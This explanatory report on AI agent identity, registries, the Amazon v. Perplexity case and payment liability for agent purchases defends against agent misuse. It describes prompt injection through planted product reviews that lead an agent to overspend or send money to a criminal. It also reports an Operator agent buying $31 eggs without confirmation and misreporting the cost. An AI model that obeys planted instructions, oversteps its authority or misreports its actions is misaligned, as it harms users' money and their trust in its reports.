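Adding signatures to agents' web requests should be easier than adding them to email was, because a few companies operate most of the popular agents, while millions of organisations send email. But although a mailbox provider can treat unsigned mail as suspicious once most legitimate mail is signed, a website can't do the same with unsigned requests without turning away human visitors, who don't sign theirs. An unsigned agent in an ordinary browser therefore still looks like a person. Nobody seems to have measured whether signed requests have reduced abuse.

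### Tying an agent to a person

Chan and colleagues describe identity binding as a two-step process. Someone first verifies the identity of a person or company, then links that identity to an agent or to something the agent has done. The link needn't be public. A hotel could learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent, while a court could get the person's name.

Banks already have to verify their customers, so an agent that uses a bank account can be traced to its owner. But many websites collect only a username, and two agents that meet online have no comparable way to check each other. Labels attached to messages are only a partial solution because someone can remove them. Chan and colleagues also suggest binding agents to others who share responsibility, such as a manager who reviews an agent's work or an insurer that covers its mistakes.

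Identity binding can help to show whom an agent was acting for when it agreed to a contract. It also makes it harder for one person to pose as thousands, for instance in an online vote. And it can make strangers more willing to deal with each other, just as passengers are more willing to ride with drivers whose identities a ride-hailing company has checked.

The hotel can know the principal's name without knowing what the principal agreed to. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose adding this information to OAuth and similar login systems. Their design uses three digital tokens. The first identifies the user, the second describes the agent, and the third is a delegation token, signed by the user, that connects the two and sets limits.

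A guest might give an agent a delegation token that expires the next day and lets it book one room in Lisbon for two nights in March, for no more than £300. If the agent tries to book a suite for £500, the hotel's software can refuse automatically. The guest can revoke the token early, but this helps only if the hotel checks for revocations before it accepts a booking.

South and colleagues also want software to turn instructions in ordinary language into permissions that a person can inspect. That works for a price limit, but not for "somewhere quiet near the river", which no hotel's booking system can check. A valid token also doesn't prove that an agent is following its user's wishes. An agent hijacked by a planted review still has a valid token, although the price limit caps the loss at £300.

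Agents can also copy themselves, which makes limits harder to enforce. If 100 copies of the agent present the same token to 100 hotels, they could spend £30,000 without any booking exceeding the £300 limit. Either the token must be usable only once, or something has to track the total spent across all the hotels.

NIST has been working on the same problems as part of a wider programme on agents. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026) asked what information an agent's identity should include, and whether that identity should last for one task or stay fixed. It also asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. By October, the agency had moved on to design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

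NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It considers this especially important in finance and health care, where people must be able to prove who did what. NIST also thinks existing methods for delegating access can work for many uses of agents, which fits South and colleagues' decision to build on OAuth.

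### A registry that withholds the name

Twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, regulators, standards bodies and industry met in August 2026 for a workshop on infrastructure for AI agents. Hadfield and colleagues describe the ID system they designed, which is meant to make an agent's principal traceable without revealing the principal's identity to every business.

The principal registers an agent with a third-party registry and receives a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". As with a number plate, a stranger can see the identifier but needs the registry to find the principal's name. "Pairwise" normally means that each business sees a different identifier for the same agent, so a hotel and an airline can't combine their records about a guest.

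The registry also holds a profile of the agent, which can include the AI model it uses, the tests it has passed, its principal and what that principal has authorised. A business can ignore the agent's identity, confirm that the identifier exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile. A neutral third party, called an escrow, can hold sensitive details and disclose them only through due process of law after the agent has caused harm.

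| Method | Which agent is it? | Whom does it act for? | What may it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | A claim that anyone can fake | Not shown | Not shown |
| User's password | Not shown | The account holder | Anything the account holder can do |
| Web Bot Auth | The operator, with proof | Not shown | Not shown |
| Delegation token | The agent described in the token | The user who signed | Whatever the token allows |
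| Workshop registry | The registered agent | Normally withheld until due process | Listed in the profile, if the business asks |

Suppose a company registers an agent to book hotel rooms at a group rate and resell them, although the hotel's terms ban resale.

1. The registry checks the reseller's company records and passes its name to the escrow. It issues the identifier 7F3K for use with this hotel.
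2. The agent asks for 40 rooms for one night at £120 each. The hotel doesn't require an identifier for one or two rooms, but it does for larger orders. The registry confirms that 7F3K is valid.
3. The hotel asks what the agent may do. The profile shows that its principal has authorised it to book up to 50 rooms, but not who the principal is, so the hotel accepts the order.
4. The evening before the stay, the agent cancels 30 rooms that the reseller couldn't sell. The hotel fills five of them and loses 25 × £120, or £3,000.
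5. The hotel blocks 7F3K immediately and saves its records of the booking.
6. The registry refuses to disclose the name without a court order. The hotel shows a court its records and its losses, and the court orders disclosure.
7. The escrow releases the reseller's name but no information about its dealings with other businesses. The hotel can now sue for its £3,000.

The hotel can block the agent within minutes, but finding the reseller could take months. Few hotels would go to court over a single £120 room, so for small losses, blocking the agent matters much more than identifying the reseller. Pairwise identifiers make blocking less effective, because the reseller's agent can visit the next hotel under a different identifier. The registry could fix this by counting complaints against all of an agent's identifiers and warning other hotels without naming the reseller.

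Hadfield and colleagues leave several practical questions open, including who would run the registries and how long they would keep records. Due process could also be complicated if the hotel is in Portugal, the registry in the US and the reseller in Brazil.

This system also works only where someone asks for an ID, and agents can break into a computer system without registering. Hadfield and colleagues introduce their proposal with the attack on Hugging Face, but a registry would have helped there only if OpenAI had attached an identifier to all the traffic leaving its tests.

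### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known legal dispute over agent identification concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an assistant that can shop on Amazon while the user is signed in. Amazon knew whose account was in use but not whether the person or the assistant was using it.

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). In its complaint, Amazon says that Perplexity's Comet browser sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Chrome and to respect Amazon's decisions about agents. Perplexity replied publicly that users have a right to choose their agents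 and that companies shouldn't restrict this choice "to deliver more ad revenue" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law used against the author of the Morris worm, and a similar Californian law. A district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on 9 March 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't authorised access by Perplexity's shopping bots, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the injunction before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

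On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains how the result depended on Comet's design. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. On the evidence before the court, only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges concluded that "whoever" here meant the user, because the assistant is a tool and not a person. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an AI browser.

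The ruling doesn't give agents a general right to enter websites. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as saying it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". An agent whose own servers contact Amazon directly might get a different result. The court also left Amazon free to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

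This may encourage developers to run agents inside users' browsers, where websites have more trouble recognising them. Ropes & Gray tell developers that such designs are less likely to raise problems under the hacking law. A developer can still sign requests from a user's browser, but it must either protect the private key on a computer it doesn't control or produce the signatures on its own servers.

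Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, and the court refused on 10 September. According to the August opinion, an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling depended heavily on how those servers worked, so new evidence about them could matter.

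Contract law may suit Amazon better than the hacking law. Ropes & Gray point to the case of hiQ Labs, which collected public data from LinkedIn and won an important ruling under the hacking law. LinkedIn later won on breach of contract, and the case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages. But contracts could also expose users. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, warns that people might face legal claims if they don't check whether every site they visit permits their agent.

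Amazon also started blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, on 20 September, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see users' passwords. Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

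The case is back in the district court, with no final ruling on whether Perplexity must identify its agent. Amazon's position gives developers little reason to identify their agents voluntarily, because an identified agent is easier to block. Disclosure would probably become the norm faster if websites offered identified agents something in return, such as a reliable booking interface or fewer security checks.

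### Criminals and anonymous users

Criminals can avoid registration, use stolen identities or pay someone else to register. In 2009, Mexico began requiring people to register their mobile phone numbers, but it repealed the rule three years later after an assessment found that the rule hadn't helped prevent or solve crimes.

Registration can still help a business decide where to look for fraud. Suppose agents apply for 10,000 accounts at a bank, and 100 of the applications are fraudulent. If 9,000 come from registered agents and 20 of these are fraudulent, the fraud rate is about 0.2%. The other 1,000, from unregistered agents, include 80 fraudulent applications, a rate of 8%. The bank can concentrate its checks on these 1,000 without knowing who the criminals are.

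But 920 of those 1,000 applications are honest. Some may come from people who have a good reason not to register, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner. Identity checks also inconvenience people who don't use agents, because a website may ask them to prove they're human.

South Korea's experience shows how little a broad identity rule can achieve. From 2007 the country required large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post comments. The regulator found that the share of abusive comments fell by less than one percentage point. In 2011 hackers stole personal data on about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The constitutional court struck the rule down in 2012.

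The workshop proposes requiring identification only for riskier actions. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to how people need ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. An agent could look up train times anonymously but might have to identify itself before renting AI chips. This is a good principle, but it needs rules about who may ask for ID. If checking an ID takes a hotel no effort, it may start asking everyone for one, which would make an optional system compulsory in practice.

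### Gatekeepers

A company that checks agents for many websites can also decide which agents may use those sites. Web Bot Auth limits this power in one respect, because any operator with a website can publish a key without anyone's approval. The IETF group also warned in its plans against creating new chokepoints around the identity of non-browser software.

A valid key doesn't guarantee access. A new developer may sign every request correctly and still not have its agent on the lists that large intermediaries keep. Websites can also use identification to favour their own products. Amazon has a shopping agent that can buy from other companies' websites, so Amazon competes with some of the agents it excludes.

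Civil liberties groups raised related concerns in the Perplexity case. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which the browser maker Mozilla joined, also supported Perplexity.

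Gatekeepers would remain even if nobody built ID systems. Amazon blocked Muse even though, by Amazon's account, Muse didn't identify itself. Competition between registries would help, as would a rule requiring large intermediaries to publish their reasons for blocking an agent and let its developer appeal. Competition authorities could also stop a dominant shop from excluding rival agents while sending its own agent to other shops. These measures don't require a new protocol, so governments could adopt them later, but small developers may not survive long enough to benefit.

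### Certificates that mislead

An agent's profile is useful only if its contents are true. Benjamin Edelman's 2009 paper *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* found that sites with TRUSTe's privacy certificate were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. Edelman argued that because TRUSTe checked so little, its certificate appealed most to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways.

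The US Federal Trade Commission later found that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 in a settlement announced in 2014.

Edelman found that certificates from a competitor, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were a better guide. This suggests that certification can work if the certifier really checks. For agents, a registry could show who verified each part of a profile and when. For example, it could confirm a principal's identity from official records but mark a safety test as the developer's own claim. Regulators could send registries false applications to see how many they accept, much as researchers tested DNA suppliers. A certifier that earns its money from the companies it approves needs some penalty for approving too many.

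### Access built for the authorities

If a registry stores names so that courts can obtain them, an intruder can steal them. The US phone system has a similar weakness. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires carriers to design their networks to allow court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024, US officials said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several carriers and copied some of the information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

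The danger was already known by then. In 2004 and 2005, intruders in Greece misused wiretapping functions in Vodafone's equipment to eavesdrop on the phone calls of more than 100 people, including the prime minister. By that time, American carriers had spent a decade building their own systems around CALEA. After the Chinese intrusions, the US telecoms regulator ruled in January 2025 that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks, but withdrew the ruling in November.

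An agent registry can be less dangerous than a wiretap, because it can hold names without holding anyone's conversations. Its designers could also encrypt each name and divide the key among three organisations, so that reading a name would require two of them to cooperate. An intruder who broke into only one would get nothing useful. But a government that could compel two of them could still identify an agent's principal, so perhaps the organisations should be in different countries.

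The registry may also learn too much in ordinary use. If every hotel asks it to confirm an identifier, the registry builds up a record of where each agent goes. To prevent this, the registry could give the agent a signed certificate that hotels can check without contacting the registry. But a hotel might not find out that a certificate has been revoked until it expires. With certificates that last an hour, the reseller's agent could keep booking rooms for up to an hour after the registry cut it off.

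## Payment liability, from bank cards to purchasing agents

Knowing who sent an AI agent doesn't settle who should pay when it buys the wrong thing. The United States faced a similar question about bank cards in the 1970s, and Congress answered it by making banks bear most of the losses from theft and fraud. This gave banks a reason to make cash machines secure, though the law didn't specify how. New payment schemes for agents can record what a user approved, but they mostly rely on existing card rules to determine who bears a loss.

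### Unsolicited cards

In the late 1960s, American banks mailed people credit cards they had not requested. At a hearing in Chicago, Congressman Frank Annunzio recalled that thousands of these cards had flooded the area and that fraud and theft had cost businesses millions of dollars (House Committee on Banking, Finance and Urban Affairs, *The Consumer Credit Protection Act Amendments of 1977*, 1977). In 1970 Congress banned unsolicited credit cards and limited a cardholder's losses from unauthorised use to $50.

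The limit didn't cover debit cards, which take money straight from a bank account. Annunzio warned that in many states a thief could use a stolen debit card to wipe out someone's life savings, and the victim would have no recourse. In 1974, Shick had complained in *Some Impacts of Electronic Funds Transfers on Consumer Transactions* that the huge literature on electronic transfers ignored consumers except as a target for marketing.

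### Was it too early for a law?

Congress set up a National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers in October 1974, while cash machines were still rare. Winkler describes its slow start in *The National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers*. The commission had 26 members and nine subjects to study, including competition, privacy and consumers' legal rights. The Senate didn't confirm the commission's chairman until 1975, and a dispute over its director left it without a full staff until about May 1976. In the meantime, Senator William Proxmire proposed a moratorium on electronic transfers until Congress had reviewed the commission's report. Congress rejected the idea and let banks continue their experiments.

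Winkler doubted that these would remain experiments. Once companies as large as AT&T and IBM had invested in them, changes might become "economically impossible". Collingridge expressed the same worry three years later.

Others thought it was too early to legislate. According to Annunzio, witnesses at the first hearings on his 1977 bill advised Congress to "go slow" and wait for the commission. Consumers also showed little interest in the technology. Texas voters had just rejected electronic transfers by nearly two to one, and Iowa's largest bank had stopped a five-month trial because few customers took part.

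Annunzio drew the opposite conclusion from the lack of demand. He thought people were afraid of electronic transfers, and that banks that had spent millions on equipment might eventually force customers to use it. The Federal Reserve Board (1977) argued that a law could speed up adoption, because banks and businesses were holding back partly out of uncertainty about their rights and liabilities. It also thought institutions were better able than consumers to bear losses from unauthorised transfers, since institutions could prevent most of these transfers or insure against the losses. The commission's final report, published that October, also called for legislation.

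The Board worried that banning unsolicited debit cards would protect established networks from competition. A new network needs many cardholders before shops will accept its card. The Board therefore suggested letting banks mail cards but send the secret code only to customers who accepted them. Congress adopted a similar compromise, under which an unsolicited card doesn't work until the customer asks the bank to activate it.

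### The 1978 Act

Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in November 1978, after the abuse of credit cards but before most of the growth in cash machines. Banks installed about 1,200 cash machines a year between 1974 and 1976, and about 25,000 were in operation by 1981, according to *Selected Electronic Funds Transfer Issues*, a 1982 report from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. According to Counsel Stack's *Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, most of the Act took effect after 18 months, but two sections, on customers' losses and unsolicited cards, took effect after 90 days.

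| When the customer reports a lost or stolen debit card | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of discovering the loss | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the statement that shows the theft | $500 |
| After those 60 days | No limit on later thefts that a prompt report would have prevented |

If a customer disputes a transfer, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised it. Banks also have to offer receipts at cash machines, which give customers some evidence of their own. The Federal Reserve implemented these requirements through a rule called Regulation E.

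PIRG's *Senators Support Improving Debit Card Fraud Rights* contrasts the three tiers with the flat $50 limit for credit cards. The card networks later closed much of this gap voluntarily. According to a statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on debit cards, MasterCard adopted a $50 limit in 1997, and Visa then promised that customers who reported a problem within two days would lose nothing and that others would lose no more than $50. These changes did not require replacing any cards or cash machines. Liability rules can therefore be much easier to improve late than protocols, especially when a few networks can impose them on every bank that issues their cards.

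### Phantom withdrawals in Britain

In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, compared how American and British banks handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to refund the money unless they could prove the customer was committing fraud. British banks could usually insist that their systems were sound and that the customer must be mistaken, lying or careless.

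Some of those systems had serious flaws. Several banks stored an encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without linking it to the account number. A thief could replace the account number on their own card's strip with a victim's, then withdraw the victim's money using their own PIN. Some banks printed full account numbers on receipts, which thieves could find in bins. Victims had little chance of discovering any of this because the banks held the technical records.

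Anderson's explanation was that a bank has a reason to look for such flaws if it pays for the fraud, but much less reason if it can charge the customer. The American rule also seemed to invite little abuse, since false claims by customers cost the average US bank an estimated $15,000 a year. In *Liability and Computer Security*, Anderson went further and claimed that many security systems are at least as much about avoiding liability as about reducing risk.

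The British flaws were real, but the evidence that liability rules caused the difference between the two countries is fairly weak. Anderson didn't measure how fraud changed when a country changed its rule, and British and American banks differed in other ways, such as size and network design. Court cases and customers' complaints can show how a system fails, but not how often. Anderson was also an expert witness for about 2,000 people who sued 13 banks.

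Anderson also gets part of the American history wrong, writing that the refund rule followed a court decision that accepted a customer's word over that of a bank's experts. That case, Judd v. Citibank, dates from 1980, two years after Congress passed the Act. Anderson's comparison is best read as a plausible account of incentives with some vivid examples, not as an estimate of how much fraud a liability rule prevents.

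### How a signed mandate works

When an AI agent pays by card, the bank can see the payment but not what the user asked for. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide evidence of the user's request through "mandates", which are digitally signed records of the user's approval. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an open mandate records the user's limits, and a closed mandate ties the user's approval to a particular checkout and payment.

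Suppose a user wants an agent to buy a dozen eggs this afternoon for no more than $10.

1. The user reviews these limits and signs an open mandate with a private key, which might be stored on their phone.
2. The agent compares shops and fills a basket at one of them.
3. The agent produces a closed mandate that links the user's approval to this shop, basket and total.
4. The shop and the bank that issued the card check the signatures and compare the purchase with the limits. If the total is $31, they can refuse it.
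5. The money moves through an ordinary payment network, and everyone keeps the mandates in case of a dispute.

In simplified form, the two records might look like this:

```
Open mandate
  buy:      one dozen eggs
  total:    no more than $10
  expires:  6 pm today

Closed mandate
  approval: the open mandate above
  shop:     grocer.example
  total:    $7.40, including delivery
```

A valid signature shows that someone with the user's key approved these limits, but not that the user understood them or that the agent chose a good shop.

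### What the other schemes prove

Mastercard built Verifiable Intent with Google as a companion to AP2. It creates a record of the user's approval that shops and card issuers can check independently.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, extends Web Bot Auth so that a signed request also shows whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay. Neither protocol proves what the user authorised.

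Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe each offer a limited credential that lets an agent pay without seeing the real card number. Each company ties its credential to its own network, and nobody has published an open standard that works across networks.

OpenAI and Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in 2025 so that people could buy things inside ChatGPT. The shop remained the official seller. Stripe's payment token for these purchases was limited to a particular shop, a maximum amount and a set period. It showed the shop that Stripe backed the payment, but it didn't record everything the user had asked for. In March 2026 OpenAI narrowed ACP to finding products, which gave shops more freedom to run their own checkouts.

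In the second half of 2026, no single protocol covered a whole purchase across the web. AAIF has set up a working group on the gaps, with a chair from Shopify and a co-chair from OpenAI. One gap is that the proof of approval and the means of payment come from different systems. A user might sign a mandate for $10 while the agent holds a card credential with a $100 limit. If neither the shop nor the card issuer checks the mandate, the agent can spend up to $100.

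Better AI models won't fix this kind of problem. AAIF cites research from July 2026 that found 33 vulnerabilities in the protocols of three agent shopping platforms. The researchers demonstrated attacks that exploited weak checks during payment and worked regardless of which model the agent used.

### Who pays for a $31 box of eggs?

*Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (Joshi, 2025) describes a purchase by Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. A user reportedly asked it to find the nearby shop with the cheapest eggs. Operator bought a dozen without asking, for a total of $31, and then misreported the cost. OpenAI had given assurances that Operator would ask users for confirmation.

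US law probably wouldn't treat this purchase as unauthorised, though most people would. Under the 1978 Act, a debit card payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer makes it without authority and the customer gets no benefit. That definition excludes payments by anyone the customer gave the card or code to, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, the customer is fully liable if such a person exceeds the customer's instructions. A user who gives Operator access to a shopping account with a saved card seems to be in much the same position.

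Operator may not count as a person. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit treated a shopping assistant as a tool under hacking law. If a court treated Operator the same way here, it could conclude that the customer made the payment, so the customer would still bear the loss. A bank could also argue that the customer benefited by receiving some eggs.

The $50 limit on liability for unauthorized credit card charges probably wouldn't help either. It doesn't apply if the person using the card appeared to have the cardholder's permission. In 1978 an Alabama appeals court refused to apply the limit to a man who had lent his American Express card to a business associate with instructions to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. No court seems to have decided the same question for an AI agent.

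The user could ask the shop or OpenAI for a refund, but Joshi notes that most agent developers offer their products "as-is" and disclaim responsibility. None of the payment schemes, as AAIF describes them, determines who bears the loss, so the table below applies the existing rules to each one. A bank or shop might be more generous than those rules require.

| Scheme | Would it have stopped the purchase? | Who would probably pay if it went through? |
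|---|---|---|
| Saved card | No | The user |
| AP2 with Verifiable Intent | Yes, if the shop or card issuer required a mandate, since the user never approved a purchase | The user, though a shop that skipped the check would have a weaker case in a dispute |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | No, because Operator would be a genuine agent trying to pay | The user |
| Limited card credential | Only if its limits ruled out this purchase | The user |
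| ACP's original checkout in ChatGPT | Yes, if it waited for the user to confirm | The user, unless the shop gave a refund |
| x402, which pays in cryptocurrency | Only if the agent's wallet had a suitable limit | The user, unless the seller gave a refund |

A mandate can also work against the user. If the user had signed one for "groceries up to $50", it would have covered the eggs, and the shop could produce the signature as proof of consent. Anderson described the same danger in older bank systems, where security technology helped banks refuse refunds. The Federal Reserve reasoned in 1977 that losses should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent or insure against them. By that reasoning, OpenAI should bear the loss when its agent skips a confirmation, but it is not a party to the sale or the card agreement.

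### If someone hijacks the agent

Suppose a criminal plants instructions in a product review, and an agent that reads them sends $400 from its user's bank account to the criminal. This user has a stronger claim than the buyer of the eggs, because the criminal had no authority to take the money and the user got nothing for it. The commentary on Regulation E also treats a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the card or code by fraud.

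But this criminal never had the card or code. The user's own agent made the payment, using access the user had given it. A bank could compare this to a scam in which a caller persuades a customer to send money. The 1978 Act generally doesn't require banks to refund those payments.

A 2024 bill, the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, would have extended the required refunds to such scams. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports that the customer's bank and the bank that received the money would have split the cost evenly, so each would have paid $200 in this example. The receiving bank would then have had a reason to look for accounts that collect stolen money. Congress didn't pass the bill before its session ended in January 2025. Britain introduced a similar even split for many bank transfer scams in October 2024, with a maximum refund of £85,000.

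Tight limits in an AP2 mandate would reduce the damage, as they would in a delegation token. But if the user had allowed the agent to send up to $500 to anyone, the transfer would pass every check. To get a refund, the user might need the agent's transcript to show that the instructions came from a review, and the agent's developer may be the only one who has it.

Chan and colleagues suggest that an oversight layer, which flags risky actions and lets someone step in, could record each approval to make responsibility easier to establish. They also warn that people may ignore alerts that come too often, and that AI companies might hesitate to let users restrict purchases the companies profit from.

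### Reversing a purchase

The simplest remedy for an agent's mistake may be to undo the purchase. The Senate version of the 1977 legislation would have let customers reverse an electronic payment within three business days, much as they could stop a cheque. The Federal Reserve supported the aim but suggested instead that the shop and customer agree on a date when the payment would become final. Congress left a general right of reversal out of the Act.

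Agreed delays could work well for purchases by agents. A grocer might wait an hour before packing an order, which would give the user time to notice a $31 box of eggs. The delay could be longer for an expensive flight and shorter for a taxi. Chan and colleagues also imagine deals between two agents that become void if an independent monitor finds that one hijacked the other.

Sellers have good reason to resist reversals. Chan and colleagues point out that a shop can't predict demand well if the share of orders that customers reverse varies a lot. A hotel can plan for reversals if it always loses five of every 100 agent bookings, but not if the number varies between zero and 40. Some actions, such as a robot causing physical harm, can't be reversed and require compensation instead.

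Free reversals can also make users and developers careless, a problem known as moral hazard. Chan and colleagues propose dealing with this as insurers do, by charging users a premium or making them pay part of each loss.

Suppose that one in every 100 purchases by an agent is a $31 mistake and that the goods have no resale value. Over a million purchases, the mistakes cost $310,000. If users pay the first $10 of each one and the developer pays the rest, users lose $100,000 and the developer loses $210,000. The developer could then save $105,000 by halving the error rate, while users would still have a reason to check what their agents buy. If users paid for everything, the developer would save nothing directly by fixing the agent.

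Anderson's figure of $15,000 a year for the average US bank suggests that a generous refund rule need not attract many false claims. But the figure is for cash machines in the early 1990s and doesn't count honest customers who became careless. Customers may also find it easier to blame an agent for a purchase they regret than to deny using a cash machine.

### Limiting agents' access to money

Refund rules are designed for agents whose owners want the money back. Hadfield and colleagues are more concerned about agents that accumulate money, either because a criminal told them to or, in future, of their own accord. They point out that the new payment protocols mostly standardise how agents make transactions and don't address this problem. An agent could accumulate large sums while presenting a valid mandate for every payment.

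One solution they discuss is to heavily regulate agents' access to payment systems. Agents might have to meet compliance requirements before making payments, and regulators could restrict which transactions they make. Banks would also need procedures to freeze accounts linked to rogue agents. Because payments pass through banks and card networks, these institutions could enforce such limits without the agent's cooperation, as long as they could tell that an agent was behind the account.

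The main objection to strict limits is that they could push agents towards cryptocurrency. Hadfield and colleagues consider this especially dangerous because anyone can open a crypto wallet without proving their identity, and nobody can reverse the payments. Honest users might also switch if banks made ordinary purchases by agents too difficult.

Some agents already pay in cryptocurrency. The x402 protocol settles payments in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, partly because card payments don't suit services that cost a fraction of a cent. A ban on cryptocurrency for agents would therefore block a legitimate use. A spending limit on each wallet would restrict that use less, but an agent could evade the limit by opening many wallets.

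Hadfield and colleagues think identity checks throughout the economy would be burdensome and hard to impose uniformly. They suggest that AI companies instead train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly approves it. This could work for agents that run on the companies' own servers, but people can remove the training from a model they download. For agents built on downloaded models, governments would have to rely on the issuers of the largest stablecoins, who can freeze individual wallets, and on the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

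## Governments as standard-setters, from OSI to agent standards

In the 1980s, governments in Europe, North America and Asia backed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a planned set of standards for connecting any computer to any other. The US government told its agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI, but the internet's protocols, TCP/IP, became dominant instead. Governments are now trying to influence the standards for AI agents. The US and Singapore are doing this mostly through voluntary guidance.

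### How OSI lost

The historian Andrew Russell's *OSI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013) recounts that in 1977 representatives of the British computer industry proposed a committee to write open networking standards. They wanted customers to depend less on IBM and the national telephone monopolies. Delegates from ten countries held their first full meeting in early 1978. General Motors became a leading supporter because its dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers used largely incompatible equipment.

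Any interested party could take part in developing OSI, which made the work slow. Computer engineers wanted to send each packet of data independently, while telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first, as for a phone call. They couldn't agree, so they included both designs, making OSI larger and more complicated. Delegates also argued over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". An American delegate recalled that IBM's representatives played the others "like a violin"; IBM had its own networking system to protect.

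The committee published OSI's basic model in 1984, and standards for email and other functions followed. By then TCP/IP was already running on a real network. Companies could use it for free but had to buy the OSI standards on paper, one copy at a time. In *OSI*, a reply to Russell's article, the engineer Chiappa (2013) adds that TCP/IP's head start was "really a Big Deal" because of network effects.

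### A rule about buying

The US version of OSI was called GOSIP. According to the IETF's *Explaining the role of GOSIP*, the government published it in August 1988, adopted it as a federal standard in February 1989 and planned to make it a purchasing requirement in August 1990. *GOSIP Overview* describes the rule as "compulsory and binding" for new networking products and major upgrades.

But agencies didn't have to use OSI. In *GOSIP & compliance*, Nowicki (2022) recalls a NASA network manager pointing out over lunch in the 1980s that suppliers only had to show they offered OSI. An agency could order from one of those suppliers and keep using TCP/IP.

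OSI products were also scarce. History of Computer Communications, an online history, explains that this shortage and a bewildering choice of OSI protocols encouraged agencies to buy TCP/IP products. In 1987 even the Corporation for Open Systems, an industry group that promoted OSI, chose TCP/IP for an internal network because the computer maker Sun Microsystems didn't support OSI yet.

Manufacturers bore much of the cost. Sun had a team working on OSI and only one person, Nowicki, on TCP/IP, yet its OSI product earned very little. Sun's marketers called the product "strategic", a word that became a Silicon Valley joke about products that powerful people liked and nobody bought. Another engineer on the same mailing list had written a plan to move a US military network to OSI, and is sure it was shelved. No overall estimate of these costs seems to exist. The agencies probably lost little,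 since they could easily avoid the rule. A 1995 revision dropped the requirement to buy OSI, and GlobalSpec's *Profiles for Open Systems Internetworking Technologies (POSIT)* lists all three versions of the rule as withdrawn.

The timing was wrong in two ways. Committees wrote OSI before anyone had much experience of using it, and the purchasing rule took effect after TCP/IP had built a large lead. *GOSIP*, a trade report from the time, noted that TCP/IP had a "massive installed base", especially within the federal government. In terms of Arthur's model, officials tried to draw buyers away from TCP/IP with an incentive far too weak to offset its lead.

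### TCP/IP had a mandate too

The US government also paid for TCP/IP, so OSI is weaker evidence than it looks that officials shouldn't try to pick winners. DARPA funded TCP/IP's designers and helped pay researchers to build it into popular operating systems. It also mandated TCP/IP on its own network, the ARPANET. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the older protocol there, so its contractors had to switch or lose their connection.

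| | TCP/IP on the ARPANET, 1983 | OSI in federal purchasing, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule covered | Using the network | Buying equipment |
| Working software | Available and tested | Scarce |
| What happened to those who ignored it | They lost their connection | Usually nothing |
| Who had to comply | A small community of researchers | The whole federal government |

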